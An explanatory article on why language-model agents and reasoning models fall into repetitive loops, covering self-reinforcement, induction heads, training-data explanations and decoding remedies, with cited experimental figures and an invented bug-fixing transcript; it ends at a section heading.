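# Why language-model agents repeat their own earlier actions as their context fills with them

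## What is in an agent's context, and what counts as repeating?

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a search or a shell command. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, the text it reads before writing its next action. These agents tend to repeat their earlier actions. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models, describes this in an agent playing the video game Pokémon Blue. Once its context had grown well past 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans.

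The observation is anecdotal, as the report acknowledges, with no count of repeats and no comparison with a shorter context. Joel Zhang, a developer with no tie to Google, built the harness, which kept the agent's actions in the context, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. The agent was therefore reading a mixture of recent actions and condensed older ones, and it is unclear from the remark which of these it drew on, or whether the length of the context caused the problem. A blog post, *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, quotes the remark and then makes the stronger claim that the agent "became fixated on repeating past actions". *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), in which models play a game of getting from one Wikipedia page to another, includes two runs by a later model, Gemini 3. The model spots a loop in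 its path and corrects it in one run, but in the other it makes the same choice at several steps and never gets out of the loop.

### The agent loop

An agent's context is everything the model reads when it produces its next output. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex builds its context. The context begins with instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either answers the user or writes a tool call, which is a function name with its arguments, for instance a shell command that prints a file. If the model writes a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the context, and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop ends when the model answers the user.

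Write Cₜ for the context at step t, aₜ for the action the model writes, and oₜ for the observation, meaning whatever the environment returns, error messages included. Then

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + aₜ + oₜ

where the plus sign means "append". Many agents also write out some reasoning before each action, and that goes in too. Nothing already in Cₜ changes. In Codex the old context is, in Bolin's words, "an exact prefix of the new prompt", and the reason is cost. The provider can reuse its earlier computation only for an unchanged beginning, so an edit to an old turn throws that saving away. When the user switches to another working directory, Codex adds a message with the new directory and leaves the old, now false, one where it was. Past actions stay in the context by default because they are cheap to leave there, whatever they do to the agent's next choice. The limit is the context window, the maximum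 number of tokens for one call to the model. As a conversation approaches it, Codex swaps the history for a shorter version.

Here is an invented agent fixing a bug. Each line shows an action and, after the arrow, the observation.

```
1  open_file("client.py", line=1)     ->  lines 1-80
2  open_file("client.py", line=81)    ->  lines 81-160
3  run_tests("test_client.py")        ->  1 failed: test_retry
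4  edit_file("client.py", line=97)    ->  saved
5  run_tests("test_client.py")        ->  1 failed: test_timeout
6  open_file("client.py", line=81)    ->  lines 81-160, with the edit
7  run_tests("test_client.py")        ->  1 failed: test_timeout
8
```

The model reads lines 1 to 7 to write line 8, and it wrote the left-hand side of each of those lines. Three of them contain identical test commands, and three others open the same file.

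The agent's own words make up a minority of its context, since a short request for "lines 81-160" returns eighty lines of code. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that observations, the results returned to the agent, make up around 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a harness for software tasks. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports over 85% at the end of runs by agents that search for documents. But observations vary a good deal, while actions use a small set of tools and always have the same format. The agent's actions fill the context in the sense that every earlier point where the model had to write an action now holds one it wrote, and it has to write another.

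### From context to action

A language model produces an action one token at a time. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, the software that runs it picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the context. The probability of an entire tool call, such as the test command above, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the context and the tokens before it. Each occurrence of a piece of text in the context tends to raise these probabilities for the next occurrence, an effect called self-reinforcement.

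Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so researchers add their logarithms instead. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, and it multiplies the odds by about the same factor when the probability is small. An action with a probability of 1% rises to 2.7% with one nat, 7.4% with two and 20% with three.

The difference in log-probability between repeating a call and moving on can be much less than a nat. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied repeated actions mainly in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. At 250 points where the agent had repeated itself to no purpose, they compared the log-probability of the repeated call with that of the call that later broke the pattern. The call that broke the pattern scored higher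 at 49.6% of the points, and the average gap was about 0.14 nats in its favour, a factor of roughly 1.15 in probability. The model was not locked into repeating, so a modest push in either direction could have changed which call it made.

The software then uses the probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same context gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random, with a temperature T that sets how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, a token whose log-probability is one nat higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely. At T = 0.5, the gap doubles to two nats and the ratio becomes 7.4. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

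### Repeats, loops and lookalikes

An exact repeat is an action identical to an earlier one in the same run. Lines 5, 6 and 7 of the invented transcript are all exact repeats, but the first two are reasonable. Line 5 checks whether the tests pass after the agent's edit, and line 6 shows the edited code. Line 7 is a waste because nothing had changed since line 5, and the same failure came back.

Line 7 is a loop, a repeated action that returns the same observation as before. Chen and colleagues define this formally by pairing each action with its observation, xₜ = (aₜ, oₜ), ignoring differences in spacing and argument order. Step t is a looping action if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. A run loops if it contains at least one such step, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop. In one of their real examples, an agent was counting clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for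 an unvisited server, got the position 3,0, and ran the identical search twice more over the following steps. The search had to return 3,0 each time because the agent had not marked that server as visited.

The definition correctly excludes most sensible repetition. A test rerun after an edit returns a new result, and so does a request resent after a network failure, if the network has recovered. In Qwen3-8B's runs with summarized histories, about three in ten repeated calls returned something new. The definition works less well for polling. An agent that checks a long job twice and reads "still running" both times counts as looping, even though the agent learned from the second check that the job still hadn't finished. Detectors differ in how much of this repetition they allow. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck only when the same action has returned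 the same observation four times in a row. Loop rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same rule.

An agent can also imitate the form of an earlier action without copying its content exactly, as when line 2 of the transcript repeats line 1 with a different number. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicates, which they define as calls to the same tool with different arguments, where either the change is small or the observation is identical. With its full history available, Qwen3-8B produced near-duplicates in 46.7% of its actions and exact loops in 6.6%. Near-duplicates can come from an agent that is stuck or from one that is reading a file in successive chunks.

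How a run ends helps somewhat to distinguish loops from repeats that only look like them. With the full history, the odds of failure in runs that contained a loop were 1.62 times the odds in runs without one. For near-duplicates the ratio was 0.68, so they were more common in tasks the agent solved. These ratios can't safely be read as the harm each kind of repetition does, because the ratio for repeats that returned a new observation was 2.00, higher than for loops. A hard task makes an agent check and retry more, and also fail more often. The figures still justify leaving the lookalikes out of the loop rate.

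### Four candidate causes

Reading a transcript will not reveal why an agent repeated itself, because different causes can produce the same repetition. In the server search, the earlier call was in the history, where the agent could copy it. An earlier call may also have been lost in a summary before the agent made the next one. The server was still unmarked, so the original reason for searching still held. And most of this agent's actions were searches anyway.

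To separate them, an experimenter can stop a run just before the agent acts and make two copies of its context, one with the earlier call and its observation and one without. The experimenter then samples the next action several times from each copy and compares how often the agent repeats the call.

If the model repeats actions by copying text from its context, deleting the earlier actions should make repeats rarer. This kind of copying depends on the exact sequence of tokens, not on whether the action succeeded, so an error message after the call should do little to stop a repeat.

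If an agent repeats itself because it has lost the record of its actions, deleting that record should make repeats more common, and keeping it intact should nearly eliminate them. This explanation fits agents whose harness summarizes the history. Summarizing raised the loop rate in most of the models Chen and colleagues tested. The explanation does not easily account for an agent that repeats a call that still appears verbatim in its context.

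The agent may also derive the same action again from the same situation. The task and the environment have not changed, and whatever made the call look right the first time still does. If so, deleting the earlier action from the context should return the agent to the rate at which it would have chosen that action before ever taking it, and that rate can be high. At 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the context as it stood before the agent first ran the action, and the model chose that action in 73.7% of samples. Under greedy decoding, an identical context must give an identical action. A plain agent never has the same context twice, because its context grows at every step, but a harness that summarizes can reduce a history in which the agent has acted and one in which it has not to the same text. Even so, greedy decoding is not the whole explanation. When Chen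 and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, with summarized histories, 63.3% of runs looped, against 57.3% under greedy decoding. The higher figure comes from a single run of the benchmark, so the rise may be noise, but one would expect a fall if determinism were the cause.

The agent may also repeat an action because it prefers familiar actions to exploring. If the familiarity comes from training, deleting one record of the action from the context should barely change the repetition rate. If it comes from how often the action occurs in the context, deleting one record of twenty should lower the rate slightly, but the same drop is expected if the agent is copying. Paraphrasing the old calls separates these last two explanations, because it removes the tokens to copy while leaving the action just as familiar.

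Deleting the record of an earlier action also shortens the context, so a careful experiment replaces the record with filler of equal length. Deletion can also leave later lines that refer to a result the agent can no longer see. If the record both makes the agent more likely to copy the action and discourages repetition by showing that the work is done, deleting it removes both influences, and the change in the repeat rate shows only which was stronger at that point in the run.

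## Why does repeated text make further repetition more likely?

Language models wrote repetitive text before anyone ran them as agents, and researchers first studied self-reinforcement in ordinary prose. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens each. They called a continuation repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of continuations were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of texts written by people.

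The result seems odd, since a good model should assign higher probability to human-like text than to repetitive text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so human prose, unlike a passage made only of the most likely tokens, regularly includes less probable words. They also found a feedback loop in which each repetition of a phrase in the context raised its probability. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly generated ones.

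### Measuring the feedback loop

Holtzman and colleagues showed the loop in a graph but gave few statistics on it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured it in more detail in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. The model had 750 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They then took 1,000 sentences from Wikitext-103, 1,000 from a collection of books, and 1,000 made of random tokens. They pasted each sentence into the context up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability that the model gave to every token of every copy.

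Their own example is "I love oranges". They compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". The only difference is that the second context already contains the whole sentence once. Number the copies from 0, so that copy 0 is the original. Xu and colleagues define three measures for copy n, each averaged over the tokens of the sentence and then over the sentences:

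- TPₙ is the average probability of the tokens in copy n.
- IPₙ is the share of tokens with a higher probability in copy n than in copy 0.
- WRₙ, the winner rate, is the share of tokens that have risen in this way and are also the most probable choice in the whole vocabulary, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

One earlier occurrence raised the probability of over 90% of tokens (IP₁) in all three sources. All three measures kept rising as the copies accumulated, then levelled off. The measures rose faster for real sentences, which had higher initial probabilities than random strings, and reached high values after a few copies.

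This last finding applies to agents because a model tends to assign high probability to text it has written itself, especially if it used greedy decoding. Appearing in the context should therefore raise the probability of an agent's own earlier action more than that of an equally long but surprising line in an observation.

Xu and colleagues then tried to train the effect away. Their method, DITTO, makes artificial training texts by repeating one sentence until the context is full. If pₙ is the probability of a token in copy n, and pₙ₋₁ the probability of the same token one copy earlier, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

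loss = −log(1 − |pₙ − λ·pₙ₋₁|)

The loss is zero when pₙ, a token's probability in the current copy, equals λ times pₙ₋₁, its probability in the previous copy. The probability should therefore stay level from copy to copy at λ = 1 and halve each time at λ = 0.5, the value used for open-ended text. If a token had a probability of 0.8 in the last copy, the target at λ = 0.5 is 0.4, and a model that gives it 0.9 has a loss of −log(0.5), or about 0.69. Training treats pₙ₋₁ as a fixed number, so the model can't reduce the loss by changing the earlier probability. Half of the training updates used these artificial texts and half used normal ones, because a model still needs to repeat names and set phrases.

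Training with DITTO cut the share of duplicated four-word sequences in greedy continuations from 44.20% to 22.00%, compared with 1.10% in human text. Duplicated sentences fell from 14.50% to 2.85%, and the model became slightly better at predicting real text. When Xu and colleagues repeated their measurement on the retrained model, the probability of the repeated sentence dropped as the copies accumulated. A transformer therefore doesn't have to reinforce repeated sentences. Ordinary training produces this tendency, and 10,000 further training steps with DITTO reversed it for sentences repeated back to back.

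An agent rarely repeats itself back to back, though, because an observation comes between two calls and the calls often differ in an argument. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to this case. Yan and colleagues first tested repeated whole sentences on two families of models with up to 65 billion parameters. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A", the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Random strings also approached a probability of 1, unlike in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Yan and colleagues suggest that their models' greater size or much larger training data may explain the difference. The training data looks like the better explanation, because their smallest model had only 125 million parameters and every size they tested showed a strong effect.

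Next they kept a few tokens of the sentence constant and replaced the rest with new random tokens in every copy. A single shared token was enough to start the effect. With two shared tokens side by side, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. With other tokens between them, it rose to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference. The effect was stronger in larger models. A series of calls to one tool with different arguments looks much like these texts, because the function name and brackets stay constant while the content changes. The constant parts should therefore reinforce each other, making an agent more likely to call the same tool again even if it never repeats a call exactly. However, the gaps in this experiment were no longer than a sentence, while an observation between calls can run to thousands of tokens.

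Self-reinforcement also helps a model follow a format. Yan and colleagues gave a model several worked multiple-choice questions as examples, but masked out the questions and the text of the options. The repeated option letters and the word "Answer:" still led the model to reply with one of the letters A to D. An agent's earlier calls should similarly help it write the next one in the right format, and removing self-reinforcement altogether would remove this help.

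### How a push becomes a loop

Suppose an agent has just repeated an action and will repeat it at each further step with constant probability p. The probability that it makes exactly k more repeats before doing something else is pᵏ(1 − p), and the average number of further repeats is p/(1 − p). This average is 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99, so when p is already high, a small increase makes loops much longer.

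With self-reinforcement, p rises as the repeats accumulate. If the probabilities at successive steps are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the average number of further repeats is

p₁ + p₁p₂ + p₁p₂p₃ + …

because each term is the chance of getting at least that far. Take some invented values: 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, then a ceiling of 0.99. The average is now about 35, where a constant 0.5 gave 1. Hardly any run comes near this average, though. Half of the runs never repeat the action again, and about a third reach the ceiling, where they can expect another 99 repeats. An agent like this would appear to work normally in most runs and get completely stuck in the rest.

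Greedy decoding involves no chance. Once every token of the repeated text is the most probable choice, the model keeps repeating that text unless something lowers the probability. In plain prose nothing does, which is why Xu and colleagues' winner rate matters more for greedy decoding than the average probability. In an agent, the new observation might lower the probability.

In this calculation, p is the probability of a whole action, but the measurements above are for single tokens. A call of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 12%. At 0.99 per token, the probability is 82%. A model therefore repeats a long call reliably only when each token's probability is very close to 1, and most of the increase in the call's probability comes as token probabilities rise through the last few percentage points.

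### Training data or trained network?

One family of explanations for why a model learns to expect repetition is based on the training text. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) analyse a Markov chain, a simplified model in which the next word depends only on the current one. They attribute repetition to high-inflow words, which many other words lead to with high probability. After one of these words, the text can easily return to it and form a loop. Their remedy is to merge the high-inflow word and the word before it into a single new word.

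A model that predicts each word from only the previous one has the same chance of repeating a loop of words each time, so it can't explain why repetition becomes more likely. Xu and colleagues make this objection, arguing that a probability that grows with the number of earlier copies must depend on much more of the context than the last word.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) also studied training text in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, but used GPT-2 instead of a simplified model. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by repetitiveness, divided them into six equal parts, and trained a separate model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold. This result alone shows only a correlation, since repetitive texts may also differ in subject and style.

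Li and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. During training, the researchers blocked attention to phrases that occurred more than once in a text, at a rate of 60%, so the model had to predict the next token without them. The share of duplicated four-word sequences in its greedy output fell from 32.64% to 2.14%. Hiding the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 22.66%.

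But perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 21.98 to 28.26. Looking back at repeated phrases evidently helps prediction, because names and topics do recur in human writing. Li and colleagues confirmed this on a normally trained model. When they hid the earlier occurrences of a text's topic words, the model gave the later ones a noticeably lower probability, though hiding grammatical words made no difference. Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word has appeared in a passage of English Wikipedia, the more likely it is to appear again. A model trained to predict such text should learn to raise the probability of repeated words, but it doesn't learn as well when to stop, because people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row.

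Li and colleagues claim that repetition in the training data is the more fundamental cause, and that other remedies work because they penalize it. They have good evidence for high-inflow words. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that also repeat within a sentence worked about as well as merging all high-inflow pairs, and merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs did not help. Their case against DITTO is weaker. In their run, DITTO reduced duplicated four-word sequences only from 32.64% to 28.34%, whereas Xu and colleagues had halved them. The two groups used different models, so the size of DITTO's benefit remains uncertain, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

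The other family of explanations attributes repetition to the trained network, particularly to circuits that copy text. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Li and colleagues' second experiment is consistent with this explanation. A network without access to repeated phrases during training has little chance to learn to copy them, so the experiment may have worked by preventing these circuits from forming.

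Training data alone doesn't seem to explain why models repeat themselves, since models of similar size trained on the same text can loop at very different rates. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 models that other groups had trained. He started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens, always took the most probable next token given only the last two, and recorded how many starts ended in one token repeating forever. This happened in 43.2% of starts for Pythia-160m but 5.2% for GPT-Neo-125m, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text collection. The difference held across sizes, with rates of at least 36% in four Pythia models and at most 5.2% in three GPT-Neo models. The larger GPT-Neo models reached a newline about as often as the Pythia models did, but then produced something else instead of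 repeating it.

So the same text can produce networks that behave differently in a loop. It is doubtful how far this applies to agents, which read thousands of tokens. When the models could read the last 16 tokens instead of two, the self-repeating endpoints vanished in four of six. Vera Zúñiga also points out that a comparison of finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training. His comparison of models trained with and without duplicate documents is weak evidence too. The share was similar (45.8% and 42.7%), but the deduplicated collection was smaller, so its models were trained on much of it twice.

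The two explanations are best combined. Words often recur in human text, so predicting repetition is often correct, and the network that training happens to produce determines how strongly the model predicts it and when it stops. Someone running an agent can't change the training text or the network, only the context and how the software picks tokens.

### Loops in reasoning models

Training data with less repetition made the problem less visible for a time. In Li and colleagues' test, Meta's Llama 2 duplicated 38.52% of four-word sequences before any further training. The figure was 8.93% after training on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, and 36.80% after training on a more repetitive set.

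Looping returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a mathematics contest for American high schools. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature, and looped less as the temperature rose. Most models looped more on harder problems. With greedy decoding, for example, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% of its attempts at easy ones.

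OpenThinker3-1.5B is a distilled model, or student, which its developers trained on text written by a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops to errors in learning. In one case, they had the teacher continue the student's text from just before the loop began, also with greedy decoding. The teacher made progress and did not loop, though this is only a single example.

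An experiment with small transformers shows how a learning error can turn into a loop. The models were trained on walks that begin at a start node, move to a hub, and have to reach a goal at the end of one of five paths leading out from the hub. In the training examples, the walk takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Returning to the start is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the hub is hard because the model has to look ahead to the goal. A model that can't tell the five paths apart splits the 0.7 evenly among them, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable step, even though the correct step was more than twice as probable in the training examples. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable step, the walk moves repeatedly between the start and the hub. The trained model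 reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with the 20% it would get by picking a path at random.

Raising the temperature breaks the loop but doesn't help the model identify the right path. In a version where the training walks sometimes tried wrong paths too, the model at temperature 1 still took 67.4 steps on average, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. Many agent tasks offer a similar choice between actions that are easy to get right, such as rerunning a test or reopening a file, and harder ones, such as finding the correct edit. If an agent is unsure which of five edits is correct, it may give each one a lower probability than reopening the file.

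The second mechanism appears even when nothing is hard to learn. Here the training walks picked one of the five paths at random each time, so a perfect model would give each a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, in the same direction at each return to the hub. Its first choice was the same on two successive visits in 80.46% of cases. Its second choice also stayed the same in 60.29% of cases, even though greedy decoding never takes it, which suggests that the model was not just copying its last move. Greedy decoding found the goal in 44.43% of walks, and sampling found it in about 99%. Pipis and colleagues then changed the training walks to favour paths not yet visited, by a margin of 0.1. After that, greedy decoding never revisited a path and always found the goal.

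Both mechanisms can start a loop without any copying, because the model derives the same action again from the same situation. Deleting the record of past actions might even cause repeats in a model trained to favour untried paths, since it can identify those paths only from the record.

Self-reinforcement comes in afterwards, and Pipis and colleagues call it a catalyst. In the version with wrong paths, they replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only goes back and forth between start and hub. Without these examples, the model's probability of going back stayed roughly constant during a loop. With them, it climbed towards 1. One explanation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. An ordinary walk completes one round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a looping example always does, so each round trip multiplies the odds that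 the text is a looping example by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. These odds start at about 1 to 1,000. After five round trips they are about 2.4 to 1, and the best prediction is that the loop will continue. A large collection of web text surely contains some pages that repeat a line hundreds of times, so a model trained on it can have a sound statistical reason to expect that a text which has looped five times will loop again.

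In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens before the first verbatim repeat. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to provoke loops, such as square roots to many decimal places and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62.00% of them. Commercial models looped much less often. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.71% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.29%. Newer models have since replaced these two, and the problems were chosen to cause loops, so the figures don't show how often a current agent will loop.

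Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of a looping response into 200 groups according to the model's internal state while it wrote them. The response began to cycle through the same few groups before it repeated any sentence word for word. In this early stage the wording still varied, though sentences often began with "But" or "Wait". A detector built on these internal states caught between 64% and 76% of loops in advance, depending on the model, usually about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens early. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal responses, which is too many for a harness that would stop a run at every alarm. It is unclear whether agents also go through such a stage before an exact repeat. The near-duplicate calls that Chen and colleagues counted in their agents were more common in tasks the agent solved, so similar calls alone would be a poor warning sign.

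The two studies disagree about size and distillation. Pipis and colleagues found less looping in larger models of the same family and more in distilled students, while Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and either factor. Part of the disagreement about size comes from adding two kinds of loop together. From the 8-billion to the 32-billion version of Qwen3, loops of repeated sentences fell from 10.43% to 4.29% of responses, as Pipis and colleagues would predict, but loops of repeated digits rose from 18.86% to 26.43%, so the total hardly changed. The disagreement about distillation is real. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped about half as often as the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so distillation alone doesn't make a model loop.

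### Remedies in the decoder

The oldest remedies change how the software picks tokens without changing the model. The simplest is to raise the temperature. In Holtzman and colleagues' test, repetition became severe at temperatures below 0.9. Sampling from the full distribution almost eliminated repetition but made the text incoherent, because there are many thousands of improbable tokens and together they have a fair chance of being picked. They proposed nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value, such as 0.95. It reduced repetition to 0.36%, close to the rate in human text.

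A tool call tolerates less randomness in sampling than a story does. If a call has twenty tokens, and at each one the right token has a probability of 99% and a single wrong token has 1%, the whole call comes out right 82% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5, the right token's probability falls to 95.5%, and the whole call comes out right only about 40% of the time. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 would remove the wrong token in this example, but it would also remove any alternative to a repeated token whose probability had reached 99%. Chen and colleagues' agents, which read summarized histories, looped at least as much at a temperature of 0.7 as under greedy decoding.

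A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, describe the usual form, introduced by Keskar and colleagues in 2019, which divides the score of each such token by a number α greater than 1 before the scores are turned into probabilities. This works well in prose. With GPT-2 XL under greedy decoding, 37.82% of four-token sequences were repeats with a higher probability than at their previous occurrence. With a penalty of α = 1.5 and two adjustments, the figure was 0.84%. The adjustments address known faults of the penalty. Over a long text, it forces the model off its subject, so Zhu and colleagues apply it only to the last 100 tokens. A strong penalty also makes the model stop early, because the end-of-text token has not appeared yet and so keeps its full score.

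N-gram blocking is stricter and forbids any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text. Unlikelihood training applies a similar penalty during training, so the model learns to give lower probability to tokens that occurred earlier. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the basic version of unlikelihood training cut duplicated four-word sequences from 44.20% to 28.30%, but the probability of a repeated sentence still rose with every copy. A version that also penalized repeats in the model's own continuations reduced the duplicates to 7.60%, but its continuations often had little to do with the opening text.

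Xu and colleagues object that token-level unlikelihood training and n-gram blocking penalize all repetition, including the names and set phrases that a text needs. The objection applies even more strongly to tool calls. In the invented transcript of the agent fixing a bug, the agent runs `run_tests("test_client.py")`, edits the code and has to run the same command again. Every token of the second call has appeared before. Suppose that, at the file name, the right token has a score of 12 and the name of some other test file has a score of 9. The right name is then about 20 times as likely. A penalty of α = 1.5 reduces its score to 8, which makes the wrong name 2.7 times as likely as the right one. Blocking repeated three-token sequences would prevent the agent from writing the command a second time. These conclusions follow directly from the methods' formulas, not from experiments on tool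 calls, since Zhu and colleagues tested only English prose and Xu and colleagues tested only prose and news summaries.

Limiting the repetition penalty to recent tokens doesn't make it work for agents. After an eighty-line observation, the earlier call is far outside a 100-token window, so the penalty no longer discourages repeating it. The penalty still applies within the call the model is writing, where it lowers the score of the second quotation mark because the first is nearby. A penalty suited to agents would have to apply to a whole call and depend on what the call returned, as a ban on calls that have just failed does.

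## Which parts of a language model do the copying?

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in its context, and every layer of the network adds something to each vector. Only one kind of component, the attention head, moves information from one token's position to another. At the current position t, a head computes a query qₜ, which encodes what to match. At every position j up to t, it computes a key kⱼ, which the query is compared with, and a value vⱼ, which holds the information to pass on. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, position t gives position j the weight

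wₜⱼ = exp(qₜ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qₜ·kₘ)

where the sum runs over all positions up to t. The head averages the values using these weights and adds the result, after a further transformation, to the vector at t. Researchers say that a head attends to the positions with high weights. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, whose units, called neurons, work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

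### The induction circuit

To copy a phrase, a model has to find where the current token occurred before and make the token that followed it more likely. An attention head that compares the current token only with earlier tokens finds the earlier occurrence, which is one position before the token to copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that solves this. A previous-token head in an early layer adds information to each token's vector about which token came before it. An induction head in a later layer builds its keys from this information, so when the current token is `run_tests`, its query can directly match the token that came after an earlier `run_tests`.

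In the invented transcript of the agent fixing a bug, the call `run_tests("test_client.py")` appears on line 3 and again on line 5. Suppose for simplicity that the model splits this call into five tokens: `run_tests`, `("`, `test_client`, `.py` and `")`. The agent has just written `run_tests` on line 5.

1. In an early layer, the previous-token head has marked the `("` on line 3 as coming after `run_tests`.
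2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the current position encodes `run_tests`. It matches that mark, so the head attends to the `("` on line 3.
3. The head copies what it finds there into the current vector, which raises the score of `("`. The model writes it.
4. The current token is now `("`, and the match is ambiguous. On line 3 the next token was `test_client`, but on lines 1, 2 and 4, where the agent opened and edited a file, it was `client`.

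A head that matches only one token would favour `client` at step 4, by three occurrences to one. Olsson and colleagues note that more complex versions of the circuit match several preceding tokens. A head that matches all of `run_tests("` attends only to `test_client`. Longer matches make the circuit reproduce one particular earlier call more faithfully.

The failure message after line 3 doesn't affect the match, but other parts of the network process it and can outweigh the copied prediction.

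The circuit also has less influence on which action the agent starts than on how it finishes one. When the agent starts a new action, the current token is usually a marker that also preceded every earlier action, so an induction head would spread its attention over the first tokens of all those actions and favour the most common one. If the model writes reasoning first, the head matches on the end of that reasoning instead.

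The formula for the weights suggests one reason why more copies should strengthen the tendency to repeat. In an invented example, a matching position contributes exp(10), or about 22,000, to the sum, and each of 100,000 other positions contributes 1. One earlier copy gets 18% of the head's attention, ten copies get 69% between them, and a hundred get 96%. The share rises and then levels off, the same general shape as the self-reinforcement curve that Xu and colleagues measured, though real heads do not have such uniform scores.

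### Evidence from small and large models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points during training. For most of these models they could not read the circuit from the parameters, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the repetition continued, and raise that token's score.

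The researchers measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use its context, by how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't contain a two-head circuit, showed no such jump. When the researchers changed the architecture to let each token's key mix with the previous token's key, one-layer models showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier.

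The most direct evidence comes from ablation, which means removing a component from a trained model and measuring what changes. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, removing the heads reduced in-context learning, but the researchers call this only suggestive evidence that the heads are the main mechanism. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they showed only examples of heads that copy and that its training followed the same course. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex than the two-head circuit.

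When these heads form, a model gets better at predicting repeated phrases but can get worse where the text departs from an earlier pattern. In text from the first Harry Potter book, predictions improved where a phrase recurred, such as at the later tokens of "The Dursleys". They got worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An agent faces the same problem when it has always called a tool with the same argument and now needs a different one.

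### Why removing the circuit has a cost

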